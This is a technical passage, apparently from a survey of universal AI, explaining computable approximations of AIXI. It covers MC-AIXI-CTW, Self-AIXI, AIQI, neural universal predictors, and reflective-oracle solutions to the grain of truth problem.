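AIXItl and UCAI are far too slow to run on problems of any significant size. The agents people have run replace AIXI's class of environments, prior or planner with something much smaller. The earliest, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaced all three. Two later proposals keep a universal mixture in theory but replace the planner with predictions, either of the agent's own actions or of its future reward. Other researchers train neural networks to imitate the universal prior.

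### Averaging over trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents MC-AIXI-CTW as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It learns by context tree weighting (CTW), a method for predicting binary sequences, and plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random.

The agent encodes its actions, observations and rewards as bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which assign a probability to the next bit based on the last few bits. For example, a tree may give the next bit a 90% chance of being 1 if the last bit was 0. If the last bit was 1, the probability may also depend on the bit before it. No tree uses more than the last D bits, where D is the maximum depth.

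There are 5 possible tree shapes for D = 2 and 458,330 for D = 5. For D = 32, the smallest depth in the experiments, the number of shapes has about 760 million digits.

At the end of each branch, the tree estimates the probability from the bits it has seen there. After a zeros and b ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This rule, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, starts at ½ and gives a third zero a probability of 5/6 after two zeros.

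The prior weight of a tree is 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. The description has one bit for every node above the maximum depth, 1 if the node branches and 0 if it doesn't. Γ replaces the Kolmogorov complexity K in AIXI's prior. Simple trees still get more weight, but Γ, unlike K, can be computed.

Suppose D = 2 and the agent has seen 01 followed by 0101. The first two bits serve only as context, so the trees predict the last four.

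| Tree | Prior weight | Probability of the four bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1/2 | 3/128 | 6/512 |
| Looks at the last bit | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |
| Looks one bit further back if the last bit was 0 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |
| Looks one bit further back if the last bit was 1 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |
| Always looks at two bits | 1/8 | 9/64 | 9/512 |

The products sum to 42/512, which is the probability the mixture gives to the data. CTW finds the same number without listing the trees. It keeps one large tree that contains every context of up to D bits. Let P(n) be the estimator's probability for all the bits that followed context n, and let n0 and n1 be the contexts that extend n by one earlier bit. CTW then calculates

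W(n) = ½P(n) + ½W(n0) × W(n1),

with W(n) = P(n) at depth D. Here the bits that followed a 1 were two zeros, which have probability ½ × ¾ = 3/8. Looking one bit further back doesn't separate them, so W is also ½ × 3/8 + ½ × 3/8 = 3/8. By symmetry, W is 3/8 for the bits that followed a 0. At the root, P is 3/128, and therefore

W = ½ × 3/128 + ½ × (3/8)² = 42/512.

The method works because expanding the product W(n0) × W(n1) gives a term for every pair of subtrees, one from each side. Each factor of ½ accounts for one bit of the tree's description. A new bit changes only the D + 1 nodes on the path for the current context, so an update takes time proportional to D. For D = 32, the agent computes the exact average over all the trees by updating 33 nodes.

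The mixture now predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability 11/14, or about 79%. The tree that ignores the past still has a weight of 1/7 and gives 0 a probability of 1/2, while the other four trees give it 5/6.

Memory use is also manageable because the agent stores only contexts that have occurred. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), which describes an earlier version of the agent, notes that these usually require far fewer than 2^D nodes. With D = 96 and two percept bits per cycle, 10,000 cycles create at most about two million nodes, compared with about 10²⁹ in a full tree.

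Veness and colleagues adapted CTW to an agent in two ways. Action bits enter the context but don't update the estimators, so the agent's own choices don't count as evidence about the world. The agent also uses a separate tree for each bit of the percept, so it doesn't confuse, for example, a reward bit with an observation bit.

### What the trees can learn

The guarantee for CTW covers environments with fixed rules in which the next percept depends only on the last n cycles, for some fixed n. If D is large enough, the total expected squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles. For AIXI's mixture ξ, the total stays below K(μ) ln 2 however long the agent runs.

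For example, if each cycle has one percept bit that depends on the two bits before it, the bound on the total error over a million cycles is about 45, so the average error is at most about 0.000045 per cycle.

MC-AIXI-CTW can't fully model many simple environments because it predicts from a fixed number of past cycles. Suppose an environment gives a reward every thousandth cycle and its observations are always the same. A very short program can do this, so ξ gives the environment a high weight and AIXI soon predicts the rewards. With four bits per cycle and D = 96, MC-AIXI-CTW uses only the last 24 cycles, so it can't count to a thousand. However long it runs, it can only learn that about one cycle in a thousand brings a reward.

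### Sampling the future

The planner, which Veness and colleagues call ρUCT, estimates the value of each action from simulated futures. It builds a search tree by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current history, follow the tree downwards, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing percepts from the CTW model.
2. On reaching a history that isn't yet in the tree, add it.
3. Choose random actions from there until the simulation is m cycles long.
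4. Use the total reward to update the averages for every action on the path.

In the first step, the planner has to try promising actions often without neglecting the others. It picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(ln T / Tₐ),

where T is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, Tₐ is the number that took action a there, and C is a constant. The average reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 100 simulations, one action has an average of 0.6 from 80 trials and another has 0.5 from 20. With C = 1, their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the planner tries the second action again. A smaller C makes the search deeper and more selective.

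The averages are too low at first because they include simulations with poor later actions. As the planner chooses good actions more and more often, the averages converge to the expectimax values. This result assumes unlimited simulations and applies to the planner's model, which may be wrong about the world.

During a simulation, the agent updates its trees with the imagined percepts as if they were real, then reverses the updates afterwards. It can therefore recognise that an action would teach it something useful, as AIXI does. But it only notices benefits that arrive within m cycles, and m was at most 12 in the experiments. Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration. In one of their test problems, the agent starts by choosing 99% of its actions at random, and this share falls below half after about 6,800 cycles.

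MC-AIXI-CTW uses far less computation than full expectimax. In a version of Pacman with four actions and 65,536 possible observations, four cycles of full expectimax cover about 5 × 10²¹ histories, even without counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW used 500 simulations per decision, which take on the order of five million node updates.

Veness and colleagues also prove that an agent's average reward approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows, provided that it plans exactly with a mixture over countably many environments of the kind described above and that no mistake is permanent. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly cover their agent, because its estimators correspond to uncountably many models. The result also requires the agent to look ahead over its whole remaining life. No theorem establishes how close the agent comes to AIXI in a general environment.

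### Nine test problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. The table gives their settings. The memory column is the context depth divided by the number of bits per cycle.

| Problem | Bits per cycle | Memory in cycles | Look-ahead in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 3 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Tiger | 11 | 8.7 | 5 |
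| Extended Tiger | 13 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 25 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 6 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Kuhn poker | 8 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Pacman | 26 | 3.7 | 4 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the door with the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. In Extended Tiger, the agent can only hear the tiger while sitting but has to stand up before it can open a door. In the 4×4 grid, the agent has to find the bottom right corner, but every observation is the same, so it must work out its position from its past moves. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards in which bluffing matters.

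In Pacman, the largest problem, the agent has to collect food in a 17×17 maze while four ghosts hunt it. It sees only nearby walls and some signs of food and ghosts, and it remembers fewer than four cycles, so it can't map the maze. Tic-tac-toe needs little memory because the agent sees the whole board.

Veness and colleagues implemented two earlier general learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, to compare with MC-AIXI-CTW. They let each agent learn with exploration, then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or exceeded both on the test problems. Active-LZ learned considerably more slowly. U-Tree did well on most problems but became so slow that it completed only about 50,000 cycles in two days of training. MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't slow down over time, because the work per cycle depends on D and not on the length of the history.

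These results were encouraging at the time, but the problems are tiny by current standards. Veness and colleagues also chose the context depth and look-ahead separately for each problem, a step AIXI would not need.

Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng have since extended the approach by changing the hypothesis class. Their approximation of AIXI uses logical state abstractions, which group histories by logical properties instead of by their most recent bits. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compare Bayesian agents related to AIXI as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. The accompanying software, *AIXIjs* (2017), runs such agents in JavaScript. They include knowledge-seeking agents and one that uses Thompson sampling, drawing an environment at random from its current beliefs and acting as if it were the true one. The experiments show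 differences between the agents that theorists had predicted, and *AIXIjs* presents the experiments as probably the first such comparison in non-trivial settings.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI repeats its whole search in every cycle and keeps none of the results. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero reuse their search results by training a neural network to predict the moves that the search found to be good. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) sought a theory of this practice in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* and defined Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own actions and does almost no planning.

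Self-AIXI uses the same mixture ξ over environments as AIXI. It also has a mixture ζ (zeta) over policies:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) × π(a | h), with the sum over all policies π in a class P.

The weights ω are updated by Bayes' rule each time the agent acts, so ζ gets better at predicting what the agent will do. Let Q(h, a) be the expected discounted reward under ξ if the agent takes action a now and follows ζ afterwards. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q.

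This keeps the first maximum in the expectimax tree and replaces all later ones with averages, which are much easier to estimate. If one could sample from ξ and ζ, 10,000 simulated futures would usually be enough to estimate an action's value to within 0.01, however far ahead the agent looks, whereas the computation needed for a full search grows exponentially with the look-ahead.

Each choice is at least as good, under ξ, as what ζ would have done. The agent then learns from this choice, which improves ζ, and the next choice builds on the improved ζ. Catt and colleagues prove that for every environment in the class, the difference

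V∗(h) − V_π(h),

where both values are under ξ and π is Self-AIXI, tends to 0 in expectation as the agent gets older. Self-AIXI thus eventually does as well as AIXI by the standard of ξ. A second theorem says the same about their rewards in the true environment. It requires in addition that ξ learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over.

The theorems rest on two further assumptions. One is that P contains Self-AIXI, which is hard to arrange because Self-AIXI is defined in terms of P. The other, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", limits how much further ζ can fall short of the optimum after an action the agent doesn't take than on the agent's actual path.

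A repeated version of the earlier lamp example, which is not in the paper, shows why such a condition matters. The left button again gives a reward of 0.6 at once. The right button lights the lamp, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it matches the lamp's colour in the next cycle. These two-cycle rounds repeat forever. With γ = 0.9, the right button is worth 0.9 if the agent then matches the colour. But if ζ predicts that the agent would match it only half the time, Self-AIXI estimates that the right button is worth 0.45 and presses the left one. It never sees the lamp, so it never learns that it would have matched the colour, and ζ doesn't improve.

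This can happen even if P contains Self-AIXI. It is enough for P to contain, with equal weight, another policy that also always presses the left button but would choose the wrong colour. For γ = 0.9, the condition allows the shortfall of ζ to be up to 11% larger after an untried action, but in the example it is 35% larger after the right button.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the condition by making Self-AIXI explore, taking a random action with a small probability τ. In the example, the agent sometimes presses the right button by chance, sees the lamp and matches the colour, because that brings an immediate reward. ζ learns to predict this, the estimated value of the right button rises to nearly 0.9, and the agent switches. Kim and Lee prove that with exploration, Self-AIXI's shortfall in every environment in the class eventually stays below some ε that depends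 on τ. They still assume that P contains the agent.

Only the planner differs from AIXI's. Self-AIXI is incomputable if its environments include everything computable, because it still needs ξ.

### A test of self-prediction

Catt and colleagues tested the idea by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW, which chooses random actions in its simulations. Their version chooses them using a second CTW model that predicts the agent's own actions. They ran both agents for 10,000 cycles on five of the earlier problems. The scores are average rewards per cycle over the last 2,000 cycles.

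| Problem | MC-AIXI-CTW | With self-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction clearly helped on the last three problems. The original agent's scores also show how slowly it can learn. In the cheese maze, each move gives a reward of −1, so an agent averages −1 if it keeps moving and never finds the cheese. In the grid, the agent almost never reached the corner, which even random moves do occasionally. Catt and colleagues note that the original agent can also reach optimal performance with more data and computation.

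They describe the modified agent as approaching optimal performance on these three problems, but that seems too generous for Tiger. An agent that listens until the reports favour one side by two, and then opens the other door, earns about 1.08 per cycle on average, more than twice the modified agent's score of 0.5. The Kuhn poker scores probably include an added constant of 2 that keeps rewards from being negative, since an agent in this position can't win more than 1/18 per round on average.

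Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the differences. The modified agent still uses tree search with 500 simulations per decision, so the experiment shows that self-prediction can improve a planner but doesn't test an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction.

### An agent that predicts its return

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modeling the environment, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. They describe it as the first agent without an environment model for which anyone has proved such optimality in general environments.

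AIQI predicts the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H cycles, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. It does this with a universal mixture of return-predictors, rules that give a probability to each possible return after a history and an action. It estimates an action's value as the expected return under this mixture. With probability τ it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.

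The agent learns each return only H cycles later, when the last reward in it has arrived. Kim and Lee solve this delay problem by using N separate predictors, each of which handles every Nth cycle. N must be at least H. For example, if H = 3 and N = 4, the predictor for cycle 13 learns from the returns for cycles 1, 5 and 9. The return for cycle 9 depends on the rewards up to cycle 11, so the agent knows it by cycle 13.

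Kim and Lee's main theorem is that, for every environment in a given class, AIQI's shortfall from the optimum is eventually at most ε with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001 and M to be at least 1,000. H is then 66, and N must be at least 104. They also prove that AIQI's value under ξ is eventually within ε of AIXI's, although AIQI never uses ξ.

AIQI does better than AIXI by the standard of the first theorem. AIXI, like every deterministic policy, fails that standard for ε below 1/4 when the class is rich enough. But AIQI's random exploration can be dangerous. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI picks any given action at random at least once every 2,000 cycles on average. If one action is always available and always fatal, the chance of surviving 10,000 cycles is below 1%. The theorem still holds, because it compares the agent only with what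 is possible after the mistake. Catt and colleagues reject the stronger standards of asymptotic optimality partly because agents that meet them are certain to die.

The theorem assumes that the mixture includes the correct predictor of AIQI's own returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture, so the assumption is circular in the same way as the one for Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee satisfy it with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. AIQI therefore isn't computable in this general form. The extension of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem to randomised policies shows that it can't be computable for small ε if the class includes all computable environments.

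If AIQI learns by watching another agent, it can also fail where AIXI succeeds. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment that, in a simple case, has two-step episodes. Choosing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, choosing it only in the first step gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.3. After choosing action 1 in the first step, the agent that AIQI watches chooses it again only 15% of the time. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 gives an average reward of 0.15, so it starts with a different action when it takes over. AIXI would have learned the rules of the environment and would choose action 1 twice.

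Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, which uses context tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI-CTW did better on all three problems for the same computing time. In rock-paper-scissors, it calculates only the probabilities of 9 returns for each of 3 actions, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 200 futures of 4 cycles.

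AIQI-CTW needs less computing time than MC-AIXI-CTW, but it may not need less experience. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, and Kim and Lee reduced the number of simulations for MC-AIXI-CTW to keep its running time manageable, to only 40 in the grid. The theorem also doesn't cover AIQI-CTW, which uses at most 13 different returns and sets N equal to H, without the extra cycles that the proof needs. Nothing guarantees that AIQI-CTW's trees can represent its own returns.

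### Networks trained on random programs

No program can compute the universal prior M, but sampling from it takes only a universal machine and coin flips. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues generate sequences with universal Turing machines and train neural networks to predict them. Most of the computation happens during training, so the trained network can predict new sequences quickly. They conclude that these data are valuable for training and that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from them.

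The approach is sound because M's own predictions achieve the lowest possible average loss on samples from M, when loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual symbol. A network that reached this minimum would be performing Solomonoff induction. No network can do so exactly, because networks are computable and M's predictions are not.

A program may run forever without printing its next symbol, so anyone who generates training data this way has to stop each program at some point. The data therefore come from a time-limited version of the universal prior M, which is computable and leaves out slow programs, much as a speed prior gives them little weight.

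Long programs are also too rare to appear in the data. A particular 40-bit program turns up about once in a trillion samples, and a particular 100-bit program about once in 10³⁰. The network can predict the output of such programs only if it generalises from shorter ones. *Learning Universal Predictors* acknowledges that practical training methods may also fail to find the universal strategies that a network could represent in principle.

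If one-way functions exist, Impagliazzo and Levin's result on universal extrapolation implies that no efficient training method can produce fast networks that predict well on the output of every polynomial-time machine. Trained networks may still predict many useful kinds of data well, but no theorem bounds how far a trained network is from M, and experiments are needed to find out which kinds of data it predicts well.

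*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) relates the theory to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. It treats the shortest program for a string as a reasonable approximation to the whole sum in M. This is often adequate for estimating the probability of a string but less so for prediction, because the shortest program predicts a single continuation with certainty, while M also includes slightly longer programs that disagree with it. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* lists several more attempts since 2024 to explain deep learning in this way and expresses doubt that Solomonoff's method can serve as an ideal for machine learning.

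All these networks replace the prior, but they only predict, so none of them is an agent. Catt and colleagues suggest using strong sequence predictors such as large language models for both mixtures in Self-AIXI, the one that predicts the environment and the one that predicts the agent's own actions. They warn that Self-AIXI's guarantees no longer hold if the self-predictor is a black box instead of a Bayesian mixture.

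## Priors that contain the agent itself

The guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI assume that the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself, but AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI. The universal mixture ξ covers environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. A policy that could be approximated this way would be computable, and AIXI is not. If AIXI interacts with a second AIXI, the second agent is part of the first one's environment, so the true environment is generally outside the class and the guarantees for ξ no longer apply.

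### The grain of truth problem

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are programs that know each other's code. If each program runs the other to predict its move, neither run ever ends. No cleverer method of prediction can work for both players either. If player 1 shows heads, player 2 predicts this and shows tails, but player 1 would have predicted that and shown tails too. A halting oracle doesn't help, because a machine with one can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with a halting oracle.

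Suppose instead that the players repeat a game forever. Each starts with a prior over the other's policies, learns from play, and maximises its expected discounted reward. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each prior gives positive probability to the policy the other player actually follows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies for players whose priors give every policy in the class positive probability.

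*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The example uses a class of policies that cooperate until some cycle t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, its best response is also in the class. This is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

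Adding the missing policies one by one doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If player 2's prior leaves out player 1's best policy, we can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and possibly its best policy, which player 1's prior may now leave out. Adding that policy may change player 1's best policy again. The class therefore has to include, from the start, the best policies for priors over that same class.

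### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues give the players access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does machine T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The machine T may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle must follow two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is "yes".
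- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is "no".

Otherwise the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. This case arises when T outputs 1 with probability exactly p, and it can also arise when T sometimes runs forever.

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

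- If q is less than ½, the machine outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. The oracle must then always answer "yes", so q would have to be 1.
- If q is greater than ½, the machine outputs 0 with probability greater than ½. The oracle must then always answer "no", so q would have to be 0.
- If q is exactly ½, both outputs have probability ½. Neither rule applies, and there is no contradiction.

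The oracle's answer therefore has to be a fair coin toss. If the query used a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give q = 0.3.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β). It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (V(α) − V(β) + 1)

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If α is better, the answer is "yes", and if β is better, it is "no". In a tie, either answer will do. In matching pennies, the only consistent result is that both players show heads with probability ½. If player 2 showed heads more often than that, player 1 would always show heads, and player 2 would then always show tails.

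Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. For example, if two drivers must choose the same side of the road, one oracle makes both drive on the left and another makes both drive on the right.

### The Bayes-optimal agent as one of its own hypotheses

Leike and colleagues replace AIXI's class of environments with all those that a probabilistic Turing machine can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable environment that never ends.

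The oracle fills in any missing probability. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.5 and "no" for thresholds above 0.7. Its answers switch somewhere in between, and that point becomes the new probability of a 1. A binary search with ten questions finds it to within about a thousandth.

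The agent's mixture over this class is itself a member of the class. To predict the next percept, a machine has to divide by the probability that the mixture gives to the history so far. For ξ, this division is why a program's estimates can move in either direction. Here the machine can contain its own code and compute the divisor to any precision by asking the oracle about its own earlier predictions. These questions concern a shorter history, so the construction is not circular. It works for any prior whose weights a program can approach from below, including the usual 2^(−K).

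If the discounting is computable, a machine with the oracle can also calculate the value of each action to any precision and use the method above to choose between them, so the Bayes-optimal policy is computable with the oracle. If several such agents play a computable game, each agent's environment, which includes the other agents, belongs to the class and has positive weight in that agent's prior.

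Unlike the good predictors in the earlier proofs, this mixture belongs to the class it predicts. A machine in the class can still query the oracle to find which symbol the mixture gives the higher probability, then output the other one. But the mixture learns to predict every member of the class, so it must eventually give both symbols a probability of exactly ½. The machine's output is then random, and the prediction is correct.

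### Why the agent is limit computable

The original proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates one in the limit. It lists all possible questions and builds tables in which each of the first k questions has a probability of "yes", rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k).

The program can check a table in finite time. It runs the machine in each question for at most k steps, taking the oracle's answers from the table with a small allowance for rounding. It stops any run that needs an answer missing from the table. If a machine's output already has a high enough probability to require a "yes" or a "no", the table must give that answer with certainty. If the table passes, the program extends it to k + 1 questions and refines the earlier values slightly. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table.

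A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a table that passes for every k, so the search can always continue. Each table has only finitely many extensions, so the program revises each part of its answer only finitely often. The tables converge to a reflective oracle, but nothing indicates when a value has stopped changing. The oracle is therefore limit computable, and so are the action probabilities of the Bayes-optimal agent.

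No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could, without querying the oracle, calculate the probability that it answers "yes" to a question about the machine itself. The machine could then output the opposite of the likelier answer. Because the machine uses no randomness, its output is certain, so the oracle must answer "yes" with probability 0 or 1. Even a rough calculation can distinguish these two values, so the machine's output would always contradict the oracle's answer.

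The agent isn't computable either. Leike and Hutter's proof for AIXI requires only that the class contain the computable environment they construct, and the new class contains it. The proof also covers randomised policies, because a program could follow such a policy by always picking an action that the policy takes with substantial probability. A program can only approximate the agent in the limit, and the method above is too slow to be practical because there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions alone.

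The new class improves on AIXI in one respect, which is that its agent can be both exactly optimal and limit computable. This is possible because the oracle may break ties between actions at random. For exactly optimal AIXI, ties raise the best known upper bound to Δ3, one level above limit computability.

The 1/9 proof also no longer applies in its original form. If the program named in the proof never halts, the oracle supplies the percepts that would have been missing after action β, possibly with the full reward. A good choice therefore need not reveal whether the program halts. The disadvantage is that the oracle may fill in the missing probability without regard to simplicity.

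Speed priors make the opposite trade, gaining computability but giving almost no weight to environments that contain the agent.

### Players who know the game

Leike and colleagues show that if every player knows the game and the other players' policies, optimal policies for all of them exist and are limit computable. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, even after histories that never occur in play. Leike's thesis contains the proofs for several agents.

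Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is needed when players have to learn each other's policies. The 2016 paper claimed that the theorem applies immediately. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of policies. They define this class as all policies computable with a given reflective oracle. The class contains a policy ζ that gives every sequence of actions at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other policy in the class gives it. Each player uses ζ to predict every opponent and plays the best response to those predictions.

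Wyeth and colleagues prove that play in a repeated game then eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing policy. The players have to know their own payoffs. The 2016 paper had claimed that they also have to know their opponents are Bayesian, but this turns out to be unnecessary. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show heads about half the time, although neither tries to randomise.

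Two older impossibility results seem to rule this out. John Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the new class because it assumes, among other things, that for every randomised policy the class contains a deterministic one whose actions the randomised policy always takes with at least some fixed probability. Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random real number to each payoff, so that exact ties have probability zero. Rational players then don't randomise, and in matching pennies they can't both predict each other and play their best responses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and excludes such arbitrary payoffs. They add that the oracle can shift the players' beliefs by exactly the amount needed for a tie when it fills in missing probability.

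This answers the objection, but the result depends heavily on all players using the same oracle. If two drivers used different oracles, one might drive on the left and the other on the right, each expecting the other to choose the same side. Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify for real agents, but suggest that it may be a reasonable model of members of a common culture.

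### Players who do not know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee that play converges to an equilibrium if the players also have to learn the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game or that there is another player. Player 1 keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the time and player 2 one third. Either could win every time by changing its policy. But under each agent's prior, any change would very probably lead to a reward of 0 forever, so neither changes its policy and play never approaches an equilibrium.

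Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Suppose player 2 gives 99% probability to an environment that punishes any departure from heads and 1% to one in which tails, tails, heads always wins. The Bayes-optimal player would keep showing heads. A Thompson sampler plays tails, tails, heads in about one draw in a hundred, and when no punishment follows, it assigns less probability to the punishing environment.

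Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning its expected shortfall from the best possible value tends to 0 in every environment in the class. Leike and colleagues use this to show that if all players in any computable game use Thompson sampling over the oracle-computable environments, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of its best response tends to 1 for any ε > 0. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds, and the players don't have to know how many others there are.

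This equilibrium is weaker than the one for fully informed players, because nobody learns what would happen in situations that never arise. Like the other asymptotic standards, it allows irreversible mistakes.

The agents' policies are limit computable. By the extension of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem to randomised policies, no computable policy meets this standard.

Wyeth and colleagues require the prior's weights to sum to exactly 1 and to be computable to any precision, a condition the 2016 paper had treated as unimportant. The usual weights 2^(−K) sum to less than 1, so an attempt to sample an environment may never finish. One prior that works gives every n-bit program a weight of 2^(−2n). This prior doesn't remove any environment from the class, but the agent may need more evidence before it believes in a complicated one.

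The same construction also supplies what Catt and colleagues had only assumed for Self-AIXI, a large class of policies that contains the agent.

### Hypotheses about whole universes

All these agents still treat their own actions as inputs that their hypotheses don't predict. Meulemans and colleagues instead use hypotheses called universes, which are programs that produce the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore has to learn about itself the same way it learns about the world, and its own choices count as evidence about other agents.

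Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. If a player's choice is no evidence about the other's, defecting always has the higher expected reward. But suppose one player believes the other will make the same choice with probability 0.9. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for cooperating and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 for defecting, so the player cooperates.

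A simplicity prior favors the hypothesis that two agents are copies of each other, because describing two different agents of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the universal prior, an agent's policy and its environment are related to some degree, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

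Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of their world. But the same reasoning led the agent in the earlier speed-prior example to spend money just because spending was evidence of a world that pays well. Their convergence theorem shows that the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy is close to the best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't settle whether agents should reason evidentially.

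The agents can use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a universal mixture over machines that can query the mixture's own predictions, such as whether it gives the next bit a probability greater than p. Like Solomonoff's prior but unlike a reflective oracle, it allows the probabilities of the next bit to sum to less than one. The tradeoff is that all agents must share one prior, and each machine must compute in advance a limit on its queries per output bit. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so these agents plan approximately, looking further ahead and reducing their errors over time.

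The look-ahead has to grow. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with a fixed look-ahead, the agent never approaches its best response for some universal machines and computable environments. The result applies to Self-AIXI and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that their condition on untried actions holds for all reasonable classes.

The version with a reflective oracle is limit computable if the oracle is. The main theorem proves only that the inductor exists. The inductor can't be computable, for the same reason that M can't.

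| Agent | What its hypotheses cover | Prior | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent of Leike and colleagues | Oracle-computable environments | Any weights a program can approach from below | Limit computable |
| Players of a known game, Wyeth and colleagues | Oracle-computable policies of the opponents | Any weights a program can approach from below | Limit computable |
| Thompson sampler, Wyeth and colleagues | Oracle-computable environments | Computable weights that sum to 1 | Limit computable |
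| Embedded agent with a reflective oracle, Meulemans and colleagues | Oracle-computable universes, including the agent | Any weights a program can approach from below | Limit computable |
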